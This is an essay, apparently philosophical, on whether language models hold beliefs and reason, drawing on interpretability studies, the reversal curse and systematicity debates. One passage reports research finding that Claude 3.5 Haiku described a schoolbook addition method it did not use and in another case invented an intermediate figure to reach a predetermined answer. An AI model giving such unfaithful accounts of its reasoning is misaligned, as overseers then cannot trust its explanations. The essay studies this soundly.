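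Similar networks can learn different mechanisms for modular addition when their training settings differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that found this, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that the mechanisms share. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the account to modular multiplication, which had seemed to require a much messier procedure. The network turns multiplication into addition by treating numbers as powers of the same base and adding the exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The procedure had looked messy only because researchers had analysed it in terms suited to addition. Othello-GPT's board representation had similarly looked tangled until researchers stopped looking for black and white pieces.

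### From memorising to calculating

The network didn't use this method at first. It soon got all its training sums right but kept failing on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network changed gradually on the inside. At various points in training, they measured how well it did without the five frequencies and how well it did with only those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circular method developed, and the network came to rely on it even for sums it had already memorised, although it still did badly on new ones. The memorised answers then faded, and its performance on new sums improved sharply only at this stage.

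The main cause was probably weight decay, a penalty in training that pushes weights towards zero. The circular method needs smaller weights than a long list of answers, so the penalty favoured it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never made the transition. When the networks had enough sums to train on, they improved on the training sums and new ones at the same time.

### The memorisation objection

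Goldstein and Levinstein use these results to answer the objection that language models only memorise. On this view, a model stores the answers to a huge number of questions during training and extends them to new questions with shallow rules of thumb, so we can explain its answers without supposing that it reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models generalise too well for this to be true. Their main example is the modular addition network, which memorised at first but then learned a general algorithm and discarded what it had memorised. They also cite Othello-GPT's success with an opening that was missing from its training games.

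This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce more than memory, but much weaker evidence about chatbots. Goldstein and Levinstein call the network a language model, but its vocabulary was only 113 numbers and an equals sign. It also saw the same roughly 3,830 sums thousands of times, under a penalty that discouraged memorising them. A large model has room to keep many memorised answers alongside its general methods.

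There is evidence that large models contain both memorised answers and general mechanisms for reasoning. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the weights that matter for a wide range of inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made models much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning. The memorisation objection may therefore apply to only some of a model's answers.

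### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for intermediate reasoning steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. A single unit in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's internal calculations using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

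For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others. The graph describes the imitation, so they treated it as a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, they changed the corresponding activations in Haiku and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" separately activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features favoured "Austin". The researchers then made several changes inside Haiku.

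| Change to Haiku's activations | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Haiku completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a similar prompt about Oakland. The last change is the most informative because the prompt still contained "Dallas". If Haiku had only remembered a sentence about Dallas and Austin, making it represent California instead of Texas should not have led it to California's capital. The intermediate representation affected the answer in a way that fits its content.

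The graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku combined the two-step route with a shortcut. The shortcut doesn't show that Haiku is incapable of inference, since a Texan who can work out the answer may also think of Austin as soon as she hears the question. But a correct answer can have several causes at once, only some of which look like reasoning.

Two-step recall can also fail in a way that has no obvious human counterpart. Earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite found that a model sometimes reaches the second step too late, in layers that lack the mechanisms to complete it, even if earlier layers contain the knowledge it needs. A person who has just realised that Dallas is in Texas can take another minute to remember the capital, but a model can do something similar only by writing down the intermediate answer and continuing from there.

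Some of Haiku's steps concern meanings rather than particular words. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that much of the processing used the same features in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. The "hot" features thus had the same effect in each language, as one would expect if they represent heat.

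### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes rhymes, using a couplet whose first line ends "grab it" and whose second line Haiku ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing each word as it came and finding a rhyme at the end.

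These features influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features made Haiku more likely to write "like", which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases Haiku ended the line with the matching word. In the couplet, such changes worked only when made at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph.

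Folk psychology explains a poet's choice of words in much the same way, by saying that she wanted to end with "rabbit" and so wrote something that would lead to it. Haiku's choice of "like" depended on a word it had not yet written, and changing that word changed the words leading up to it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed planned words in the other poems, or Haiku may sometimes write without planning the last word.

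### A sum and a mistaken explanation

Haiku's method for addition was less like the one children learn at school. For 36 + 59, it used one route to estimate that the answer was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5. The second route used features that act like an entry in an addition table, linking a 6 and a 9 to a final 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

Haiku used the table entry for 6 and 9 in many contexts, such as predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Someone who had only memorised "36 + 59 = 95" could not apply it to a journal in this way. Haiku could also use a sum as an intermediate result, as in (4 + 5) × 3, where it used the 9 to reach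 27.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But inside the model they found the same parallel routes as before. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to do sums separately, by a method its explanations don't draw on.

In Fodor's comparison with Sherlock Holmes, Holmes's account of how he reached his conclusion is also an argument for it. Haiku's mistaken account of its addition is a good argument that 36 + 59 = 95, but it doesn't describe how Haiku reached the answer. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku started with a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate figure that would lead to it. People rationalise too, so neither case shows that Haiku lacks beliefs. But both show that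 a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of multi-step inference, even when every step is correct.

### How far the traces reach

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes as given where the model's attention goes, so it can miss steps that consist in attending to the right word. Researchers label and group the features by hand, and some of their changes to the model are much stronger than anything that occurs naturally. For instance, to make Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength.

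These limits matter for Fodor's condition, which requires the generalisations of folk psychology to be largely true of a system. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as "existence proofs". The Dallas experiment is strong evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step on that prompt, but it provides little evidence of how often models do so. Tests that look only at answers can cover thousands of questions, but they don't show the steps. No study here combines a large, representative set of questions with a reliable trace of how the model answered each one.

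Newer results fit the same mixed picture. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a 2025 study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line of text by rotating an internal representation of how many characters it has written. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models use a version of the circular method for ordinary addition, so the method isn't limited to tiny networks.

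Work on syllogisms was less encouraging. Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found a mechanism for judging whether an argument is valid, and others that respond to whether its statements are plausible. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are "institutions" than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. People make this mistake too, but someone who notices it can set aside what she knows about apples and check the argument's form. Beckmann and Queloz see little sign that models have the central control this requires. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

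### Which of these steps are folk patterns?

A person asked why 55 plus 71 is 13 modulo 113 would say that she added the numbers, got 126 and subtracted 113. The modular addition network can't have reasoned this way. It represents numbers as points on circles, and 126 and 13 are the same point on each circle, so no state of the network could be the thought that the sum is 126. The network instead adds by turning through angles on five circles at different speeds, which no everyday explanation mentions.

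This alone doesn't show that the network fails Fodor's condition. Fodor proposed that a mechanical process could lead from true thoughts to true thoughts without anyone being aware of how it works. In the network, the states for 55 and 71 reliably lead to the state for 13, as arithmetic requires. But a pocket calculator also gets its sums right by a method its users never think about, and few people would say it has beliefs. In both the calculator and the network, the result leads only to an output. A person who works out that her train leaves at 13:00 can conclude that she has time for lunch, or start running if she wants to catch it. The network has no desires or other beliefs for its answer to combine with.

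Haiku's answer about Dallas is much closer to a folk pattern, because the everyday explanation names the same steps that the researchers found. Haiku's internal state about Texas also combined with one about capitals to produce an answer that fits both. Some philosophers would still call this a chain of associations. Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 falls somewhere in between. Few people would say they add this way, but someone could estimate the total, work out its last digit and combine the two, and we would readily call that reasoning.

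### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a more general way to sort these cases. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it by what a system connects.

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. An earlier Anthropic model, for example, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers greatly amplified it, the model said that it was the bridge.
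- State-of-the-world understanding connects things through facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. It includes keeping track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. A system has it when it stops relying on a list of memorised facts and develops a compact circuit that produces them all.

Beckmann and Queloz use the modular addition network as their main example of principled understanding. They contrast it with a simpler circuit that completes repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" occurs early in a text, this circuit leads the model to predict "Jordan" when "Michael" next appears. The circuit works for any sequence, including random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz deny that it grasps a principle connecting facts.

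They also distinguish principles a model learns in training from those it works out when given a new problem. They thought language models were weaker at working out new principles, citing work up to 2025 on the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. But they argue that a procedure fixed in training, such as the circular method, can still be a form of understanding.

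Goldstein and Levinstein match the third tier to their condition about folk patterns of reasoning. This is partly justified, since a system that only looks up stored answers would fail both. But the modular addition network is in the third tier and has almost none of the links among beliefs, desires and action that Fodor described, so a compact rule is not enough for folk reasoning.

Reasoning doesn't require a general principle either. Someone who works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas has no principle that would replace her knowledge of individual cities and states. She combines two separate facts, and Beckmann and Queloz would place this kind of reasoning in the second tier. Much everyday reasoning is like this, including that of a woman who takes an umbrella because it is raining and there is one by the door.

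The match also fits badly with Goldstein and Levinstein's own choice of evidence. They discuss Othello-GPT at length under the condition about folk patterns, but Beckmann and Queloz use it to illustrate the second tier, which Goldstein and Levinstein don't match to any of their conditions. If folk reasoning required the third tier, the jumble of mechanisms in larger models would also count heavily against those models. Fodor's condition instead concerns whether a system's states combine in ways that fit what they are about. The change from Texas to California is better evidence of that than the circles are, though the circles are a much more elegant mechanism.

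## Reversed facts and systematic thought

Haiku answered the question about Dallas by combining two facts, but language models have had trouble reversing a single fact, which looks much easier. We expect anyone who believes that George Orwell is Eric Blair to accept that Eric Blair is George Orwell, because if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. Systematicity is a broader pattern, in which the ability to think "John loves Mary" comes with the ability to think "Mary loves John". If someone often failed in these ways, it would be hard to say that they had beliefs about Orwell or Mary at all.

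### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested reversal by fine-tuning GPT-3 on short sentences stating invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 of the facts, and the description came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The training data also stated some other facts in both orders, so the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers then asked, in new words, about the facts stated in only one order.

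| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

After training on sentences that began with "Daphne Barrington", the model gave her name no higher probability than a random name when asked who directed the work. Larger models did no better, and training a small model on more facts didn't help.

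Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. They asked ten times about each parent, in case the model named a brother or sister of the celebrity instead. This evidence is less direct, because outsiders don't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal personal information. But Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

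Results were very different when the fact was in the prompt. Given a sentence about an invented celebrity and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed the fact at least 96% of the time. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) found, using sentences about fathers and sons, that small models can still favour one order in such cases. GPT-3, however, clearly had the ability to reverse a fact but did not apply it to facts it had learned in training.

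A sentence of the form "A is B" does not always state an identity. "Whales are mammals" does not imply that mammals are whales, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that simply swapping A and B may test whether a model makes a mistake rather than a valid inference. The invented facts avoid this problem because each description was meant to fit only one person. The questions about parents involve a pair of opposite relations, mother and son, rather than identity, but a person who understands both words would make the reverse inference just as readily.

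### Why the reverse goes missing

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from how models learn. A model learns by predicting the next token, so training on a sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" changes the weights to make her work more probable after her name, perhaps by adding information about the work to the model's representation of Barrington. It would be sensible to add information about Barrington to the representation of the work too, but training doesn't do this because it wouldn't improve that prediction.

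*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a result of this kind under simplifying assumptions. If a model trains only on forward facts, the part of its weights that would store the reverse facts stays at zero. When the model receives the description, its scores for the names then satisfy

score(right name) − score(any wrong name) = 0

This is what Berglund and colleagues observed in GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than a random one.

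Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that ordinary transformers can learn to reverse facts, so the type of network does not fully explain failures to do so. They trained the transformers on artificial facts in which each person had a single unique symbol instead of a name made up of several tokens. Many of the facts appeared in both directions, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one. The networks reversed these well, scoring from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first.

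Wang and Sun think names cause two difficulties. A model recognises a name in its early layers but prepares to produce one in its later layers, and it may fail to connect the two resulting states to the same person. Names also overlap, so learning about one John Smith can disturb what the model has stored about another. They designed a network that predicts representations of people rather than their names. It could reverse facts, but it did worse as more people shared a first or last name.

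If Wang and Sun are right about the first difficulty, it matters greatly for Fodor's condition, which depends on different states having matching contents. A system with one state for Pfeiffer as the subject of a sentence and an unconnected state for Pfeiffer as the answer to a question could have accurate information about her in both states and still be unable to combine it.

### Newer models and new kinds of training

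Researchers soon found ways to reduce the effect. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once in the normal word order and once with the order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

Another method hides some of the words in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in from the words on either side. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two versions of it on invented celebrities. BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly. Gemma 3, a 2025 model that predicts the next token, scored 45.0% when trained on a copy of the sentence with gaps followed by the full sentence, and close to zero with ordinary training. The method worked only because it sometimes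 hid the name, so the model had to recover it from the description. When the researchers never hid the name, both models scored 0%.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then found little sign that the successful models had a single representation of each fact that served both directions. The model's state when it completed a fact forwards was far from its state when it did so backwards, and a linear probe found no consistent mapping between the two. The models seemed to have stored two separate entries, although the probe could have missed a more complicated connection. This makes the success look less like inference and more like the training sentence taught the model to go from Barrington to her work and, separately, from the work to Barrington.

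Among widely used models, the gap is now much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They first checked that a model could complete the fact in its original context, then asked about it in both directions. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it reasoned before answering, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2.

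With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the original for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. But a model with only a forward connection could also do well on these questions. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk and recognise the answer. Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model list some bands and check each one. This would still be an intelligent use of the stored fact, but it would not show that the model had stored it in both directions.

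It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better learning. Berglund and colleagues pointed out that a very large training set states many facts in both orders, which would hide the problem. A fact on Wikipedia has probably appeared elsewhere in other words. The near-zero scores for Gemma 3 suggest that ordinary training still has this weakness when a fact is new and appears in only one order.

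### A lapse of memory or of thought?

People have trouble with reversed recall too. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have found similar effects with other memorised sequences. Someone who has learned German vocabulary by translating it into English may understand "Schmetterling" but be unable to recall it when asked for the German for "butterfly". We don't conclude that she lacks the belief that "Schmetterling" means "butterfly". Calderon and colleagues compare the models' difficulty with reversed recall to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They compare the feeling that one would know the word if one saw it to the models' ability to pick out the right answer.

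This reply works much better for newer models than for GPT-3. The newer models' gap of 9 points, which nearly disappears with some reasoning, looks like an ordinary human weakness. GPT-3's fall in accuracy from 96.7% to 0.1% does not look like one, and Berglund and colleagues knew of no effect in people as stark. A student who has learned German vocabulary in one direction usually has at least a vague idea of it in the other, whereas GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a wrong one.

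Another reply is that failing to reverse a fact stored in memory need not be a failure of thought. When the fact is in the prompt, it affects the model's activations, and the model can reverse it, as GPT-3 does easily. Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that activations represent the world, so it is reasonable to test their hypothesis on facts the model is currently processing.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connect this contrast with experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to the right place when they later became hungry or thirsty, so they had learned the locations before they needed them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models are bad at this kind of learning because training stores information in a form suited to the task at hand. In people and other animals,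 memories of particular episodes may make up for this weakness. The researchers imitated such memories with a system that always put the relevant training text back into the prompt, and found that it could use the text much more flexibly, including for reversals.

This is a good defence of the claim that models can reason about information in the prompt. It gives less support to the claim that they have beliefs, because at any given moment we aren't thinking about most of what we believe. A woman can be asleep or thinking about lunch and still believe that her sister lives in Leeds. If a language model has lasting beliefs like this, its weights must store them, and it should be able to use a belief whenever it becomes relevant. The rats' knowledge of the maze met this standard better than GPT-3's knowledge of Daphne Barrington did.

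### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

GPT-3 could process the reversed sentence about Barrington and failed only to derive it from its training, so the reversal curse is not strictly a failure of systematicity. In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a more basic problem for neural networks, concerning which thoughts a mind can have.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Nobody understands this sentence but is baffled by "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that this can't be an accident. If the mind represents the first sentence with a structure of symbols such as

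*I*(*a*, *b*, *c*)

then it must have a symbol for each person, a symbol for introducing, and a way to put them together. It therefore has everything it needs to build *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*) as well. The same structure explains some inferences. A rule that replaces *a* with "someone" leads to the thought that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and the rule works for any other names.

A neural network might represent the whole sentence with a pattern of activity that doesn't contain separate patterns for Ann, Bill and Claire. Nothing then guarantees that it can represent the rearranged sentence. Training might give it that ability, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why every mind with one of these thoughts has the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language that has only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A list of the four would let a speaker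 use the language perfectly but would not explain why no speaker has just three of them.

If the argument is right, neural networks either can't account for systematic thought or can do so only by carrying out the operations of a symbolic system. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that networks aren't automatically systematic, but proposed a way to make them so. A network could combine a vector for Ann with a vector for the role of introducer to produce a vector for Ann as introducer.

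Fodor's condition on mental representation is less demanding than this challenge, because it doesn't require a system's design to guarantee the folk patterns. A network that had merely learned to be systematic wouldn't provide the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn ask for, but the relations among its thoughts could still fit the folk patterns.

### A network that learned small languages

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported such a network in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages whose words stood for coloured discs or for ways of arranging them. In one group of languages, three words had the following meanings, though the actual words were nonsense such as "blicket" and "kiki".

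| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| red thrice | red red red |
| red surround green | red green red |
| red after green | green red |

Each test gave the network some examples from a new language and a phrase to translate. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, so the network had to work out how to combine it with the others. Millière and Buckner report that the trained network was as accurate as people on new instructions and made some characteristically human mistakes. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

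Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the same examples but tested 100 other phrases, with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 of the phrases correctly under every assignment, but it got 25 wrong every time. It could translate "green surround green after green thrice", where green is the colour that had appeared only by itself. When they changed the first word to "red", so that the correct answer was "green green green red green red", it succeeded in only 46% of cases. Changing the order of the examples raised this to 64%. The network did much worse when the colour that had appeared only by itself was yellow than when it was green, although nothing in the language makes yellow special.

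The network also could not learn a word for repeating a colour nine times, or only once, although its training included words that repeat a colour between two and eight times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another network without any words for four repetitions, it could not reliably learn one afterwards. They didn't run these new tests on people, but they strongly suspect that people would pass, which is hard to dispute for the case of four. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also found that the original network failed several examples of this kind.

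Goldstein and Levinstein cite Lake and Baroni as arguing that large language models have full compositional structure, meaning that they build complex representations out of reusable parts. But Lake and Baroni's network had a tiny vocabulary and was trained only on the type of task it later had to perform, so it was not a large language model. Its success shows that a transformer can learn to recombine parts fairly well when its training rewards exactly that, but not that training on ordinary text has the same result. Lake and Baroni found that GPT-4 got only 58% of their task right. Equally, the network's trouble with a ninth repetition is weak evidence about a model trained on trillions of words.

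Tests closer to ordinary language have had mixed results. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers were almost perfect at using familiar words in new places within familiar structures, but failed almost completely when phrases were nested more deeply than in any training sentence. Later work traced part of this failure to the notation the tests required for answers, and transformers improved considerably when researchers changed it.

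### Klein on format

Colin Klein, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks that language models represent the structure of language without using structured representations. In *What Do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) distinguishes what a system represents from the format it uses. A photograph of a family tree can carry the same information as a genealogical database, but only the database lets a program move from a person to her cousins. Klein defines a format by the operations it allows and by what those operations leave unchanged. A set has no order, a list has a single order, and a tree or network has more structure than a list. Klein holds that human language processing needs formats with more structure than a list, such as trees and networks.

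Klein's argument starts from a mathematical property of transformers in which every token can draw on every other. Let *X* be the sequence of vectors that the transformer *T* receives, and let *P* be any rearrangement of it. Then

*T*(*PX*) = *P* *T*(*X*)

Rearranging a transformer's input vectors and then running it gives the same result as running it and then rearranging the output. Klein calls this permutation invariance. A model that received only the words and continued "cats eat fish and" with "rats" would have to continue "fish eat cats and" with "rats" too. Designers avoid this by adding a code for each token's position to its vector. Klein concludes that the format itself is still an unordered bag, and that word order is part of the content these models process, like a number written on each tile.

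Most chatbots use transformers in which each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so adding words to the end of a prompt leaves the model's states for the earlier words practically unchanged. Klein argues that this gives the representational format an order but no further structure. The word "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" but a noun in "To fish, you are a giant". A reader can go back and reinterpret the word, but the model's state at "fish" is the same in both sentences. Klein infers that language models don't process language as people do, but have learned how texts continue, much as a person learns to write a routine office email. Klein archived the paper as an unfinished draft, noting some dissatisfaction with it but standing by the general argument.

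The argument is weakest where it infers what the vectors can contain from how they are arranged. The state at "fish" can't change, but the state at "giant" can record that "fish" was a noun, and the model can use that later state in everything it writes afterwards. Klein admits that later states could in principle carry the structure of the whole sentence, but sees no obvious mechanism for this in a transformer.

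There is some evidence of such mechanisms, at least for simple cases. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study which found that language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing by adding a shared marker to the vectors for both. Prakash and colleagues found markers that work similarly for characters, objects and drinks. These markers link particular tokens, and Klein thinks the basic operations of a transformer don't provide such links. But matching a character with a drink is much simpler than analysing a complicated sentence, so the evidence weakens Klein's argument without refuting it.

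Even if Klein is right about format, that counts mainly against language models having a language of thought, and Fodor's condition doesn't require one. A model would meet this part of the condition, whatever format it used, if it linked Ann, Bill and Claire correctly in every sentence and drew the right conclusions from each.

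## Changing one's mind on evidence

Someone who believes there is coffee in the pot stops believing it when she sees that the pot is empty. We expect anyone with beliefs to revise them like this, and to do so because the new information counts against them. A blow to the head could also remove the belief, but then she would not have revised it for a reason. Language models often correct themselves when a user points out a mistake, but their weights don't change during the conversation, and philosophers disagree about whether such a correction is a change of mind. Some of the clearest evidence about what does change inside a model comes from tiny networks that read strings of letters.

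### Working out a hidden state

Imagine a machine that is always in one of three states, which an observer can't see. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 for each. It then prints a letter. State 1 usually prints A, state 2 usually prints B and state 3 usually prints C. The usual letter has a probability of 0.85, and each of the others has a probability of 0.075. An observer who knows all this but sees only the letters can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each state is:

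P(state | letter) = P(letter | state) × P(state) / P(letter)

Suppose the three states start out equally probable and the machine prints A. The probability of state 1 rises from a third to 0.85, and the other two fall to 0.075 each. Before the next letter, the observer has to allow for a possible move, which lowers state 1 to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725 and raises the others to 0.11375 each. The machine then prints B, so she multiplies each figure by the probability that the state would print B:

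state 1: 0.7725 × 0.075 ≈ 0.058

state 2: 0.11375 × 0.85 ≈ 0.097

state 3: 0.11375 × 0.075 ≈ 0.009

Dividing each by their total gives 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. A single B has made state 2 the most probable, but a B after two As would not have.

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
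| A, A, B | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |

How much the observer changes her mind depends on what she already had reason to think. A fixed link from the letter B to state 2 would not produce this pattern.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next letter in strings from this machine, without giving it any information about the states. A linear map closely recovered the ideal observer's three probabilities from the 64 numbers that make up an activation in the last layer. This was a demanding test because the probabilities for all possible strings form a fractal when plotted, with similar patterns at ever smaller scales. The map still worked when they fitted it to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. The match disappeared when they shuffled which probabilities belonged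 to which string.

Another network learned to predict a process that outputs two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The first bit doesn't affect the odds for the second, but it does matter for the third. Shai and colleagues found that the network kept information about the first bit even when it didn't need it for its next prediction. Distances between its internal states matched distances between the ideal observer's probabilities (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found this pattern only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

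Goldstein and Levinstein say that the network in effect represents its credences, or degrees of belief, about the hidden state. They also use the result to answer the objection that a system without senses can't connect its words with the world, since the network estimated something that never appeared in its input. The result is good evidence for that reply but weaker evidence of reasoning, because Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updating and did not edit its estimates to see whether its predictions changed. Their processes had only three to five states and two or three possible tokens. They expect that a model would have to compress its estimates for ordinary text, because it would need to track far more possibilities than its activations have room for.

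### Learning from examples in a prompt

GPT-3's in-context learning is not limited to colours and directions. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it continues with "Polish", although nothing in the prompt mentions nationality. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model does this by inferring a hidden "concept" that the examples share, much as the observer infers the state of the machine. Its prediction averages over the possible concepts, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt:

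P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose each example is four times as probable in a text about nationalities as in one about occupations. If the two concepts started out equally probable, the odds in favour of nationality would be 16 to 1 after two examples and 64 to 1 after three. However, prompts differ from the training text, since a biography of Einstein doesn't normally jump to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the predictions still become as accurate as possible with enough examples, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the unusual format obscures.

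They tested this on small networks trained on artificial documents, in which five concepts determined which tokens tended to follow which. The networks became more accurate when the prompt had more examples or longer ones, as the theory predicted. They failed to learn from examples if all the training documents came from one concept, or if the prompt used a concept that was missing from training. Their learning was therefore more like choosing among familiar concepts than discovering a new one. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers behaved like Bayesian predictors even on kinds of function that were missing from their training.

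Xie and colleagues trained their own networks with GPT-2's design, although Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as comparing GPT-2 itself with a perfect Bayesian. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how a model trained on ordinary text behaves. One result also fits less well with rational updating. When the researchers rearranged the same four examples, accuracy often varied by 10% to 40%, but the order should not matter to someone who treats each example as a separate piece of evidence. GPT-3 has a similar weakness.

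Researchers have since tested large models against a more exact requirement. Someone who updates rationally can't expect her forecast to drift in a direction she can already predict, because she should then have moved it already. Suppose she thinks a bent coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and would raise this to 70% after seeing another head. She must then be prepared to lower it to 45% after a tail, so that her expected future forecast equals her present one:

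0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply statistical assumptions, cites a study from the same year which found that large models violate it and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

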